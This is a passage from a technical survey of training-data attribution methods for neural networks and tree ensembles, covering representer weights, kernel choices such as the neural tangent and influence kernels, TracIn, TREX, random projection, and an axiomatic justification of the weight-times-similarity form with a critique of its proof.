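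This situation is normal for last-layer features. With 50,000 training images and 512 features, the rank of K is at most 512, so the vectors v with Kv = 0 form a space of at least 49,488 dimensions. Tsai and colleagues always use α_i = −s_i/(nλ), because it measures how sensitive the loss is to the surrogate's prediction at each point. This convention is reasonable and gives equal weights to identical points with identical targets, but we can't tell from the surrogate's predictions alone that it is the right one.

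### The 2023 case-deletion test

To compare the recipes, Tsai and colleagues ran the case-deletion test described earlier, removing the training points with the most negative scores. They used two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and two text datasets, Toxicity (online comments) and AGnews (news stories). They reduced each dataset to two classes of about 6,000 training examples, for instance world news and sport. The models were small three-layer convolutional networks, with about 95,000 parameters for images and 1.6 million for text.

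The final figure is the average rise in the output at the test point after retraining, taken over deletion levels of up to 10 per cent of the training set. It was computed for 10 random test points on each of 50 networks per image dataset and 200 per text dataset, giving 500 cases for each image dataset and 2,000 for each text dataset.

All three recipes used the neural tangent kernel of the trained network, so differences between the recipes come only from the weights. This kernel's feature vector is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. The table gives the average rise with its 95 per cent confidence interval.

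| Recipe | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate derivative | 1.88 ± 0.25 | 2.27 ± 0.18 | not computed | not computed |
| Target derivative | 2.41 ± 0.30 | 2.81 ± 0.20 | 1.10 ± 0.21 | 1.88 ± 0.27 |
| Tracking | 3.52 ± 0.48 | 3.26 ± 0.19 | 2.08 ± 0.23 | 2.56 ± 0.27 |
| Random removal | −0.50 ± 0.16 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.15 ± 0.19 | 0.19 ± 0.26 |

Every method did far better than random removal, and tracking came first on all four datasets. Its lead over the target derivative ranged from 16 per cent on CIFAR-10 to 89 per cent on Toxicity. The surrogate derivative came last on both image datasets, although on MNIST its interval just touches that of the target derivative. Fitting the surrogate with this kernel required too much computation for the text networks.

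Tracking drew on the whole training run, so it had information that the other two recipes lacked. Of the two that need only the finished model, the target derivative takes less computation and did at least as well. Tsai and colleagues therefore recommend it when the training run isn't available.

This comparison removed only the points with negative scores, so it doesn't show how well the recipes find the examples that support a prediction. It also covers only two-class problems and networks far smaller than those in wide use in 2026. The same experiments also compared kernels, using tracked weights, and compared complete attribution methods.

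### Why gradients carry little information at convergence

Tsai and colleagues suggest that tracking may perform better because the loss flattens as training converges, which makes the final gradients less informative. They did not test this explanation separately.

With cross-entropy, the slope at a training point is the predicted probability minus the label. Late in training, a network with low training error has a slope close to zero at almost every point. This can change the ranking because the weights shrink by different factors. If the network gives one training point's true class a probability of 0.999 and another's 0.9999, the first point has ten times the weight of the second, although the network has learned both almost perfectly. The ranking then depends on tiny differences in confidence that may have little to do with how the model came to make its predictions.

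A mislabelled example that the network has memorised is a more serious case. Its final slope is as small as that of an easy example, so the target derivative gives it almost no weight. But during training the slope stayed large until the network fitted the wrong label, and tracking records those earlier values.

In 2018, Yeh and colleagues found an extreme form of the problem with influence functions that measure the effect on the test loss. That calculation also includes the slope of the loss at the test point. Of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, more than 300 had an influence value of exactly zero for every training point. For roughly another 200, the largest value was between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸, small enough to cause numerical trouble. In an artificial two-dimensional problem with widely separated classes, every training point had zero influence on the chosen test point. Explaining the output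 instead of the loss removes the slope at the test point from the calculation, but the slopes at the training points remain in the target derivative.

A flat training loss can explain why the target derivative does worse than tracking, but not why the surrogate derivative does even worse, because the surrogate's slopes measure its distance from the original model and the penalty keeps that distance above zero. A more likely cause is the one in the six-point example, where the surrogate's weights depend on the labels only through the model's outputs. No experiment in the 2023 paper distinguishes between these two explanations.

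### Local Jacobian expansion

Sui and colleagues wanted to avoid the refit because it depended on λ and because they found that it gave nearly the same ranking for every test image assigned to the same class. Four test images in one class had the same top three training images, in the same order. They traced this to training points with large prediction errors, whose weights dominated the small differences between test images.

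Their alternative works with the original last layer, W. They assume that training has nearly converged, so that the average gradient of the loss with respect to W is about zero. One small step uphill in the loss leads to a nearby matrix W*, where the gradient is not zero. A first-order expansion of the gradient around W* then gives

0 ≈ g + H(W − W*)

where g is the average gradient at W* and H is the curvature of the loss there. Solving for W gives W ≈ W* − H⁻¹g. Because g is an average over the training points, one can write the output at a test point x as a sum over them:

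Wφ(x) ≈ Σ (1/n)(W* − H⁻¹g_i)φ(x)

where g_i is the gradient of the loss at training point i alone. This expression no longer contains the refit or its λ. The paper goes on to rewrite each term as a weight multiplied by ⟨φ(x_i), φ(x)⟩, but doing so involves dividing by the vector φ(x_i), which isn't an ordinary operation, so the terms are easier to interpret as they stand.

Each term has two parts. The first, W*φ(x)/n, is the same for every training point, so it can't affect their ranking. The second depends on the training point, and these second parts add up to (W − W*)φ(x), which is small because W* is close to W by construction. Nearly all of the output therefore comes from the equal shares, and the parts that distinguish one training point from another almost cancel. The terms add up to the prediction, as in a kernel machine, but here the sum is little help in identifying which points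 produced the prediction. The ranking comes from H⁻¹g_i, which also appears in influence functions, and Sui and colleagues report that the two methods often pick the same training images.

In their checks, the new rankings differed between test images of the same class and hardly changed when they varied the size of the uphill step from 0.0005 to 0.01. They also repeated the label-cleaning test on three tasks, with 20 to 30 per cent of the labels flipped. On automobiles and horses, the new method had found about 60 more wrong labels than the refit after 40 per cent of the training data was checked, an improvement of 3 per cent. On film reviews the gain was about 1 per cent. The new method also worked on a tree ensemble for credit risk, where the refit isn't possible.

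These gains are modest, and the stronger argument for the method is that its rankings are stable and specific to each test point. However, the method assumes that training has nearly converged, which is false when developers stop training early to prevent overfitting.

### Weights learned by a surrogate classifier

Engel and colleagues obtain the weights by training a second classifier. For every input x they compute its similarity to each of the N training points and treat these N numbers as ordinary input features. A linear classifier then learns a table of weights A, with one weight for each class and training point, and a constant b_c for each class. The score of training point i for class c is

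A_ci k(x_i, x) + b_c / N

Dividing the constant b_c evenly among the N training points makes the scores add up to the classifier's output, but each point's share, b_c/N, doesn't measure that point's influence.

This surrogate learns from the true labels, not from the network's outputs. The network affects it only through the kernel, which Engel and colleagues build from the network's gradients. The surrogate therefore may not behave like the network, so in each case they measure how well the two agree by computing Kendall's τ between their probabilities for the correct class.

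Across eight combinations of network and dataset, including the language model BERT on a test of grammatical acceptability, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. If the probabilities only formed two clusters, with random order inside each, τ could not exceed 0.5, so the agreement goes beyond sorting easy cases from hard ones, though τ is still well short of 1. On a network trained on deliberately corrupted images, τ fell to 0.64 for clean test images and 0.57 for corrupted ones.

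Learning the weights directly also changes their meaning. In a kernel machine with the usual penalty, the weight of a training point depends on the slope of the loss at that point. Here the gradient that updates A_ci is

(1/N) Σ_j s_jc k(x_j, x_i)

where s_jc is the slope at training point j for class c. The errors at all training points enter the update, each multiplied by its similarity to point i. If six training points lie at the same location and their weights start out equal, all six receive the same updates and end with the same weight, whatever their labels. As with the refit, the weights can then reveal nothing about which of the six has the wrong label. A large weight means that similarity to the point is useful for predicting the class, which is a different claim from saying that the point's own label influenced the model.

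### Weights under sparse and low-rank penalties

The L2 penalty is poorly suited to some models with more parameters than training examples. Developers of these models often prefer a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero or makes a matrix low-rank. Tsai and colleagues' 2023 paper on high-dimensional models derives weights for both kinds of penalty. No surrogate is needed when the model already has one of these penalties.

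For a linear model ⟨θ, x⟩ the sparse penalty is λ Σ |θ_j|, where j runs over the features. Its slope for a nonzero coefficient is λ times the sign of that coefficient, so at the minimum

(1/n) Σ s_i x_ij + λ sign(θ_j) = 0

where x_ij is feature j of training point i. Solving for the sign and multiplying both sides by |θ_j| gives

θ_j = Σ α_i |θ_j| x_ij, with α_i = −s_i / (nλ)

The equation also holds when a coefficient is zero, because both sides are zero. Substituting it into the prediction at x gives training point i a contribution of α_i Σ_j |θ_j| x_ij x_j. The weight α_i keeps its usual form, but the similarity includes only features with nonzero coefficients, each scaled by the absolute value of its coefficient.

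The accompanying experiment isolates the effect of that change in similarity, because one baseline used the same loss slopes with the plain inner product ⟨x_i, x⟩. Tsai and colleagues used 20 newsgroups, a set of about 20,000 online posts with 1.36 million features. They removed the 1 to 5 per cent of training points with the highest scores and retrained a sparse logistic regression. The output fell by an average of 3.73 with the new similarity, 2.47 with the plain one and 2.58 with influence functions. The new scores also did best on the other two datasets and when the experimenters removed the most negative points, though influence functions came close in one of these comparisons (3.17 against 3.07). Scoring all the newsgroup training points for one prediction took 61 milliseconds, against 2,678 for influence functions.

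Low-rank penalties are common in recommender systems, where the model is a table of predicted ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item. Penalizing the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, pushes the table towards low rank. The loss slopes again determine the weights, but there are now two valid similarities. A predicted rating can be split among other people's ratings of the same item, using the similarity between users, or among the same person's ratings of other items, using the similarity between items.

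Either split adds up to the whole prediction, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. Tsai and colleagues merge the two into a single ranking, so the scores for a new user-item pair add up to twice the predicted rating. Many recommender systems have no nuclear-norm penalty and fix the rank in advance. For these systems, they assume an implicit penalty and drop the unknown factor of 1/λ, so the scores can rank a person's past ratings but no longer add up to the prediction.

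## How the similarity is chosen

A support vector machine already has a kernel, but for a neural network or a tree ensemble, researchers have to choose one. They usually build the feature vector from the trained model, so that two inputs are similar if the model processes them similarly.

### Last-layer features

The simplest kernel is the inner product of last-layer features, ⟨φ(x), φ(z)⟩, which the 2018 method uses. Two inputs are similar when they strongly activate the same features. Computing the features requires one forward pass per input, and storing them for a training point requires only as many numbers as the last layer has inputs.

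This kernel can't distinguish inputs that produce the same features through different weights. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, h(x) = max(0, u_1x_1 + u_2x_2), and output f(x) = v h(x), with trained weights u_1 = u_2 = 1 and v = 2. The training points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give h = 1, so they are equally similar to a test point at (1, 0), even though the first is identical to it.

### The neural tangent kernel

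The neural tangent kernel compares gradients of the output with respect to the parameters θ of every layer:

k(x, z) = ⟨∂f(x)/∂θ, ∂f(z)/∂θ⟩

Moving the parameters by a small multiple ε of the gradient at z changes the output at x by about ε k(x, z). Two inputs are therefore similar if a training step that raises the output at one also raises it at the other.

In the small network, the gradient with respect to (v, u_1, u_2) is (1, 2, 0) at (1, 0) and (1, 0, 2) at (0, 1). The test point at (1, 0) now has a similarity of 5 to the training point with the same input and 1 to the other training point. The first entry of each gradient is the last-layer feature, and the rest come from the earlier layer. In general, the tangent kernel is the last-layer kernel plus the inner product of the gradients with respect to all the other parameters.

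A network resembles a kernel machine with this kernel as long as its parameters θ stay close to some setting θ_0, because then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ⟨∂f(x; θ_0)/∂θ, θ − θ_0⟩

which is linear in θ. Over a long training run the gradients themselves change, so the kernel depends on when one computes it.

In their paper on generalized representers, Tsai and colleagues cite earlier work to support the claim that tangent kernels approximate networks more accurately than last-layer features do. Applying that claim to today's large language models is an extrapolation. The gradient-based surrogates of Engel and colleagues only partly matched the networks they approximated, and even BERT, one of those networks, is very small by 2026 standards.

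The kernel also needs far more storage, because each gradient has one entry per parameter. Tsai and colleagues tested text classifiers with 1.6 million parameters and about 12,000 training points, for which the gradients contain about 19 billion numbers.

### The influence-function kernel

An influence function estimates how the fitted parameters would change if one training point counted slightly more. Let θ minimise the average training loss, and add ε times the loss at training point i. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too, so to first order

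H Δθ + ε ∂loss_i/∂θ = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The parameters therefore move by Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∂loss_i/∂θ.

A training point affects the loss only through the model's output there, so the chain rule gives ∂loss_i/∂θ = s_i ∂f(x_i)/∂θ, where s_i is the loss slope. Multiplying Δθ by the gradient at the test point and dividing by ε gives the influence of training point i on the output at x:

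−s_i × [(∂f(x_i)/∂θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∂f(x)/∂θ)]

The factor −s_i is the target derivative, and the bracketed term is the influence kernel. Removing the training point corresponds to ε = −1/n, so its leave-one-out effect is approximately this score divided by n.

A model with two parameters shows the effect of the inverse Hessian. Suppose the loss has curvature 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second. One training point has the gradient (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and the test point has (1, 1). The tangent kernel gives both training points a similarity of 1. The influence kernel divides by the curvature, so it gives them 0.1 and 10. The training loss rises steeply when the first parameter changes, so giving one point more weight moves that parameter much less than it would move the second.

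The bracket is a valid kernel only if every eigenvalue of H is positive. Large networks usually fail this condition because the loss is flat in many directions and can curve downwards in some if training stops early. A common fix is to replace H with an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues, then add a positive constant, called the damping, to every eigenvalue.

The other obstacle is the size of H, which has about 2.6 trillion entries for a network with 1.6 million parameters. Tsai and colleagues therefore used only the last-layer parameters to compute this kernel for their text classifiers.

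### TracIn and its checkpoints

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that developers rarely train modern networks close enough to a minimum for the derivation of influence functions to hold. Their method, TracIn, follows the training run instead.

Suppose each training step uses one example. The ideal TracIn score of a training point is the total fall in the test point's loss over the steps that used that training point. The scores of all training points sum to the fall in that loss between the start and end of training.

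A step on training point i moves the parameters by −η_t s_i ∂f(x_i)/∂θ, where η_t is the learning rate. To first order, the output at x changes by −η_t s_i k_t(x_i, x), where k_t is the tangent kernel at that moment. Replaying every step would take too long, so in practice TracIn sums over a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

score_i(x) = −Σ_t η_t s_i^(t) k_t(x_i, x)

Each term in TracIn's sum is a weight multiplied by a kernel, and both can change between checkpoints. If the kernel stayed fixed, one could add up the weights into one tracked weight multiplied by that kernel. One could add up the kernels instead if all the training points' weights changed in the same proportion. Usually neither condition holds, so TracIn doesn't give a training point a single weight that could serve as its global importance.

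This version explains the output, whereas the original explains the test loss. The original therefore multiplies each term by the slope of the loss at the test point and reverses the sign. Pruthi and colleagues call training points that lower the test loss proponents and those that raise it opponents. Proponents are excitatory for the predicted class and opponents are inhibitory if the test point is classified correctly, and the reverse is true if it is misclassified.

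In a network with 240,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits, the changes in test loss that the first-order approximation estimated at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. Scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the final checkpoint did.

The choice of checkpoints matters because a network learns different things at different times. On CIFAR-10 with some labels deliberately changed, using the 30th checkpoint revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, while using the 150th revealed more mislabelled trucks.

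In that experiment, Pruthi and colleagues changed 10 per cent of the labels and ranked the training points by each point's influence on its own loss. TracIn found more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the ranking, while influence functions and the 2018 last-layer method found less than half. All three used only the last layer. At each checkpoint, a point's TracIn score is η_t s_i² k_t(x_i, x_i). Because the slope s_i is squared, the test is better evidence about the weights than about the kernel.

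### Comparing leaves in TREX

A tree ensemble offers no useful gradients. Each tree sends an input through a series of splits to a leaf that holds a number, and a boosted ensemble adds up these numbers. Brophy and Lowd build the kernel for TREX from the leaves that two inputs reach. They define three versions:

- **LeafPath** has one feature per leaf, equal to 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. The kernel counts the trees in which the two inputs share a leaf.
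- **TreeOutput** has one feature per tree, equal to the value of the leaf that the input reaches. The kernel multiplies the two values in each tree and adds up the products, so inputs can be similar without sharing a leaf.
- **LeafOutput** replaces each 1 in LeafPath with the leaf's value. The kernel adds up the squared values of the shared leaves.

The three versions can rank training points differently. Suppose a test point reaches leaves with values 5 and 3.8 in an ensemble of two trees. Training point A reaches the same leaf as the test point in the first tree, but a leaf with value −1 in the second. Training point B reaches a leaf with value 4 in the first tree, and the same leaf as the test point in the second.

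| Kernel | Similarity of A | Similarity of B |
|---|---|---|
| LeafPath | 1 | 1 |
| TreeOutput | 21.2 | 34.4 |
| LeafOutput | 25.0 | 14.4 |

Brophy and Lowd chose LeafOutput for their main experiments because its surrogates matched the ensemble better than LeafPath's and because it gives more detail than TreeOutput. Under LeafOutput, two points gain almost no similarity from sharing a leaf whose value is near zero. All three kernels treat the trees as fixed, although retraining without a training point could change the splits.

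TREX fits its surrogate to the classes the ensemble predicts. On a census dataset of about 300,000 people, fitting the surrogate took around 1,900 seconds, and each explanation then took less than 5 seconds. A version of influence functions for boosted trees took 29,900 seconds per explanation.

Brophy and Lowd give an example of how the kernel helps to trace an error. In a dataset on personal incomes, they reduced the number of people under 18 in the training set from 395 to 98, all aged 17, and changed 83 of their labels to an income above $50,000. The ensemble then wrongly predicted an income above $50,000 for a 17-year-old in the test set. When they plotted similarity to this test point, 97 of the 98 formed a separate cluster and contributed heavily to the wrong prediction. Adding up the weights by age, without the similarities, gave young people only a small positive total.

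### The 2023 comparison of kernels

Tsai and colleagues compared kernels by repeating their case-deletion test with the tracked weights held fixed. The table again shows the average rise in the output, so higher is better.

| Kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 3.44 ± 0.46 | 2.26 ± 0.13 | 1.34 ± 0.22 | 2.14 ± 0.27 |
| Tangent, before training | 3.18 ± 0.46 | 1.35 ± 0.20 | 0.63 ± 0.22 | 1.81 ± 0.27 |
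| Tangent, halfway | 3.63 ± 0.49 | 2.67 ± 0.19 | 1.90 ± 0.23 | 2.54 ± 0.28 |
| Tangent, after training | 3.52 ± 0.48 | 3.26 ± 0.19 | 2.08 ± 0.23 | 2.56 ± 0.27 |
| Influence | 3.66 ± 0.49 | 3.46 ± 0.19 | 0.42 ± 0.20 (last layer only) | 0.92 ± 0.26 (last layer only) |

On MNIST the kernels' intervals all overlap, so the choice of kernel hardly matters. On CIFAR-10 the tangent kernel does more than twice as well after training as before it. The kernel of an untrained network depends on its architecture and random starting parameters but not on the training data, so the difference comes from what the network learned.

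The influence kernel has the highest score on both image datasets, but its intervals overlap those of the final tangent kernel. It does badly on the text datasets, and Tsai and colleagues suggest that this is because they computed it from the last layer alone. That can't fully explain the result, because the plain last-layer kernel uses the same layer and weights but scores 1.34 on Toxicity, compared with 0.42 for the influence kernel. The main difference between the two is the inverse Hessian, which must have made the ranking worse, possibly because a confident classifier has almost no curvature in many directions and inverting the Hessian magnifies those directions.

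Based on these results, Tsai and colleagues recommend the final tangent kernel. It does well on all four datasets and needs no Hessian.

### The comparison of complete methods

The same paper also compares complete methods, each with its own weights and kernel. "Representer points" refers to the 2018 method, including its refitted last layer.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
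| TracIn | 4.20 ± 0.52 | 2.84 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.23 | 2.18 ± 0.27 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 ± 0.32 | 3.02 ± 0.21 | 0.26 ± 0.20 | 0.75 ± 0.26 |
| Representer points | 2.51 ± 0.30 | 1.65 ± 0.19 | 0.37 ± 0.19 | 0.86 ± 0.25 |
| Tangent kernel, tracked weights | 3.52 ± 0.48 | 3.26 ± 0.19 | 2.08 ± 0.23 | 2.56 ± 0.27 |

TracIn does best on MNIST, though its interval overlaps that of the tangent kernel with tracked weights. TracIn also takes more storage and computation, because it needs a full copy of the network at every checkpoint and a new set of gradients for each copy. The tangent kernel with tracked weights needs only one number per training point, updated during training, and one set of gradients at the end. It does better than TracIn on the other three datasets, although the intervals overlap on AGnews.

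Together, the two tables show the separate effects of the weights and the kernel. On CIFAR-10, replacing the representer method's weights with tracked weights raises its score from 1.65 to 2.26, and then replacing the last-layer kernel with the tangent kernel raises it to 3.26. On Toxicity, the same changes raise the score from 0.37 to 1.34 and then to 2.08. Changing the kernel made the larger difference on CIFAR-10, while changing the weights made the larger difference on the other three datasets.

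### What the last layer hides

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to distrust last-layer scores. Examples share much of their processing in that layer, so many training points push the same parameters in opposite directions. Each point can get a large score even when the pushes cancel and the parameters hardly move. For example, if one training point raises a parameter by 5 and another lowers it by 5, both seem influential even though the parameter ends up at its original value.

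One measure of this cancellation is the total length of all the individual pushes on a set of parameters, divided by the distance the parameters actually moved. In a small network that classifies news stories, this ratio was 16,789 for the biases (the constant terms) and 2,555 for the other weights. The network had only 102 biases, yet leaving them out of the TracIn score improved the case deletion results.

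Yeh and colleagues then computed TracIn scores from one layer at a time. For each layer, the table shows how similar the gradients of different examples were and how the prediction for the true class changed after retraining without the top-ranked proponents or opponents. Removing proponents should lower the prediction, and removing opponents should raise it.

| Layer | Average cosine between gradients | Change without proponents | Change without opponents |
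|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.035 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |

With last-layer scores, removing the supposed opponents lowered the prediction, which is the wrong direction.

The first layer of a language model stores a vector for each token (roughly, a word). An example's gradient there is zero for every word it doesn't contain, so the similarity of two texts is a sum over the words they share. The similarity also depends on context, because the gradient for a word passes back through all the later layers. For two sentences that both use "not" as a negation and have the same label, the similarity for that word was 0.34. When the second sentence used it in "not only", the similarity was −0.05.

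Yeh and colleagues removed between 10 and 100 of 50,000 online comments from the training data of a small BERT model and retrained it. Removing the proponents found by word-embedding scores lowered the prediction by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 for last-layer TracIn. With a crude score that replaced the last-layer similarity with a measure of shared words, the drop was 0.067. When the test was limited to training texts that shared few words with the test text, the word-embedding scores still did better, but the drop shrank to 0.018.

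*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) disputes part of this. Vitel and Chhabra added noise to eight language datasets, fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters, then removed the 30 per cent of training examples with the lowest scores and retrained. Scores from the final classification layer usually gave the least accurate models, which agrees with the earlier paper. But in the larger models, the best scores tended to come from early and middle attention layers, not from the word embeddings. The cancellation ratio hardly predicted which layers would work, with correlations between −0.3 and 0.3.

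The 2022 test removes a few examples chosen for one test point, while the 2025 test cleans a whole dataset, so a layer could do well on one and badly on the other. In the cleaning test, no layer or method did better than removing examples at random for one model, Llama-3.2 1B.

The last layer may also be more informative than its raw scores suggest. Vitel and Chhabra usually averaged the scores over many validation examples, so a few large values could dominate. When they instead counted votes, with each validation example's votes going to the training examples it ranked lowest, last-layer TracIn rose from 12th to joint first among the configurations for the 7-billion-parameter model.

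### Dot products and cosine similarity

All the kernels so far are dot products, which grow with the length of the vectors. Training points with large gradients can therefore rank highly for many unrelated test points. Pruthi and colleagues saw this with misclassified training examples, which had large gradients because their loss was high, and left these examples out of the lists they showed readers.

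Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Suppose a test point has the gradient (1, 1) and two training points have the gradients (10, 0) and (1, 1). The first training point ranks higher by dot product (10 versus 2), but the second ranks higher by cosine similarity (1 versus 0.71).

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) used three tests to check whether several similarity measures meet minimal requirements for such explanations. The cosine between loss gradients did best, and they recommend it for practical use.

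This cosine changes more than the kernel. For a model with one output, the loss gradient is s_i ∂f(x_i)/∂θ at the training point and s ∂f(x)/∂θ at the test point, so the cosine is

sign(s_i s) × k(x_i, x) / √(k(x_i, x_i) k(x, x))

where k is the tangent kernel. The size of the slope s_i has cancelled, and only its sign remains. A training point that the model fits almost perfectly can therefore score as highly as one that it fits badly. The cosine keeps the similarity and discards the size of the training-point weight, and the scores no longer add up to the output.

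Whether the cosine is an improvement depends on the purpose. A user who wants to see comparable cases may prefer it, because it keeps a few badly fitted examples from filling every list, but a user who wants to know what influenced the prediction needs the weights. For data cleaning, Vitel and Chhabra's experiments don't show a consistent winner. The cosine often did better than the dot product in early and middle layers, but voting, which usually helped the dot product, made the cosine worse on the 7-billion-parameter model.

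### Random projection of gradients

Gradients from every layer take up too much storage in a large network, so researchers often compress them. They multiply each gradient g, which has one entry per parameter, by a random matrix P with only m rows, and keep the m numbers in Pg. When Pruthi and colleagues applied TracIn to the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, they kept 1,472 numbers per gradient.

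For the tangent kernel, the random error in a projected dot product is typically about 1/√m times the product of the two gradients' lengths. With m = 1,000, the error in the cosine is about 0.03. This is small compared with the cosine between two close neighbours, but almost as large as the average cosine of 0.035 in the first layer of the news classifier. Projection is therefore far more reliable for finding the most similar training points than for ranking the many that are only slightly similar.

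The influence kernel is harder to compress because it contains the inverse of the Hessian. The usual justification for random projection is that it approximately preserves distances between gradients. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that this does not justify inverting a compressed curvature matrix. They replace the Hessian with a matrix F that has no negative eigenvalues, such as the average of g_i g_iᵀ over the training gradients g_i.

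Without damping, projection preserves the influence kernel for all gradients in the range of F (the directions in which F has nonzero curvature) only if P keeps those directions distinct. This requires m, the dimension of the compressed gradients, to be at least the rank of F. In a network with more parameters than training points, the rank is typically close to the number of training points, so m would have to grow with the dataset.

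Damping changes the requirement. If F has eigenvalues e_j and the damping is γ, the necessary size depends on the effective dimension:

d = Σ_j e_j / (e_j + γ)

An eigenvalue much larger than γ adds almost 1 to this sum, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. Suppose F has eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 1, and another 997 equal to 0.001. Its rank is 1,000, but its effective dimension is 3.4 when γ = 1 and about 501 when γ = 0.001.

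Hu and colleagues prove that m proportional to d/ε² is enough to keep the error within ε, relative to the size of the two gradients under the undamped kernel. The projection need not preserve directions with little curvature accurately, because the damping dominates them in the inverse. They also show that, for Gaussian projections, the worst case requires m of at least this order.

A new test point adds another source of error because part of its gradient may lie outside the range of F. This part has no effect on the exact score, but projection mixes it with the rest, which adds an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

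In experiments with three small image classifiers, each trained on 5,000 examples, the projection error began to fall once m reached roughly the effective dimension. But a small projection error doesn't guarantee useful scores. Raising the damping γ makes the projection more accurate, but it also brings the influence kernel closer to a multiple of the tangent kernel, because γ eventually outweighs every eigenvalue of F. Hu and colleagues also measured how well the scores predicted the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. Intermediate damping usually gave the best predictions, which suggests that the curvature was useful in these models.

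They therefore recommend first choosing the damping on a validation set with a large m, then setting m to 10 to 100 times the effective dimension. In the example with γ = 1, that would mean keeping 34 to 340 numbers per gradient.

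## Why a product: the axioms and their limits

Influence functions and the 2018 last-layer method start from different ideas, yet both score a training point by multiplying a weight by a similarity. In their paper on generalized representers, Tsai and colleagues argue that any scoring method that meets five conditions, or axioms, must have this form.

### The five axioms

Write e(x_i → x) for the score of training point i for the prediction at x, whatever method produces it. A training point's score for the prediction at its own location, e(x_i → x_i), is its self-score. The axioms are as follows:

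- Continuity: a small change in the test point changes the score only slightly, so e(x_i → x′) approaches e(x_i → x) as x′ approaches x.
- Self-explanation: a training point with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other. If e(x_i → x_i) = 0, then e(x_i → x) = 0 for every x.
- Symmetric zero: if two training points have nonzero self-scores and e(x_i → x_j) = 0, then e(x_j → x_i) = 0 as well.
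- Symmetric cycle: along any loop of training points, the product of the scores is the same in both directions. For three points, e(x_1 → x_2) e(x_2 → x_3) e(x_3 → x_1) = e(x_1 → x_3) e(x_3 → x_2) e(x_2 → x_1).
- Irreducibility: for any set of training points, the square table of their scores for one another has a determinant of at least zero. For two points, e(x_1 → x_1) e(x_2 → x_2) − e(x_1 → x_2) e(x_2 → x_1) ≥ 0.

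According to the theorem, a method satisfies all five axioms exactly when e(x_i → x) = α_i k(x_i, x) for some real weights α_i and some continuous kernel k.

A product satisfies the cycle axiom because both sides contain the same factors. With three points, the left side is α_1 α_2 α_3 k(x_1, x_2) k(x_2, x_3) k(x_3, x_1). The right side goes around the loop in the opposite direction. Each point still starts one step, so the three weights are the same, and the kernel is symmetric, so the three similarities are too. In the earlier ridge example with training points at 0, 1 and 3, both products are about −0.00016.

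The harder direction is to recover the weights and the kernel from the scores. Points with a self-score of zero get a weight of zero. Among the rest, link two points if their scores for each other are nonzero, and in each connected group give one reference point r a weight of 1. To find the weight of point i, walk from i to r along the links and multiply the ratios e(x_a → x_b) / e(x_b → x_a) for each step from a to b. If the scores are products, each ratio equals α_a/α_b, so the intermediate weights cancel and leave α_i/α_r. By the cycle axiom, every route gives the same answer. (The supplement prints these ratios upside down, but its later steps need them this way up.)

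Dividing each score by the training point's weight then gives the similarity, k(x_i, x_j) = e(x_i → x_j)/α_i, and the cycle axiom makes it symmetric. Irreducibility is meant to make it positive semidefinite. In the ridge example, taking the point at 0 as the reference gives the point at 1 a weight of 0.333/0.273 = 1.22, which matches the ratio of the original weights, 0.550/0.450. The overall scale is arbitrary, because doubling every weight and halving the kernel leaves the scores unchanged.

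### The problem of negative weights

For a single training point, the table in the irreducibility axiom has one entry, the self-score, so the axiom requires α_i k(x_i, x_i) ≥ 0. A Gaussian kernel gives every input a similarity of 1 to itself, so under the axiom no weight can be negative. The point at 3 in the ridge example violates the axiom because its weight is −0.720. Almost any two-class kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel also violates it, because its inhibitory points need negative weights. Tsai and colleagues themselves evaluate their methods by removing the training points with the most negative scores.

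The supplement doesn't resolve this. It doesn't restrict the signs of the weights, and it cites only Mercer's theorem, a result about kernels, to show that products satisfy irreducibility. But the determinant of the score table is the determinant of the kernel matrix times the product of the weights, so an odd number of negative weights can make it negative.

In the other direction, the supplement defines a point's similarity to itself as the absolute value |e(x_i → x_i)/α_i|. This keeps the diagonal of the kernel matrix from being negative, but weight times similarity may then not equal the self-score. Suppose two training points each have a self-score of 1, the first point's score for the second is 0.5, and the second point's score for the first is −0.5. These scores satisfy all five axioms (the determinant is 1.25). The scores between the points require weights of opposite sign, but the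 self-scores require both weights to be positive, so no kernel can produce all four scores.

The theorem as printed fails in both directions. A small fix is to multiply each training point's scores by the sign of its self-score before applying irreducibility, and to require that two points' adjusted scores for each other never have opposite signs. This allows negative weights, and the proof then works for the scores among training points with nonzero self-scores.

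### Adding up to the prediction

The efficiency axiom is separate from these five. It requires the scores to sum to the model's output at every test point:

Σ e(x_i → x) = f(x)

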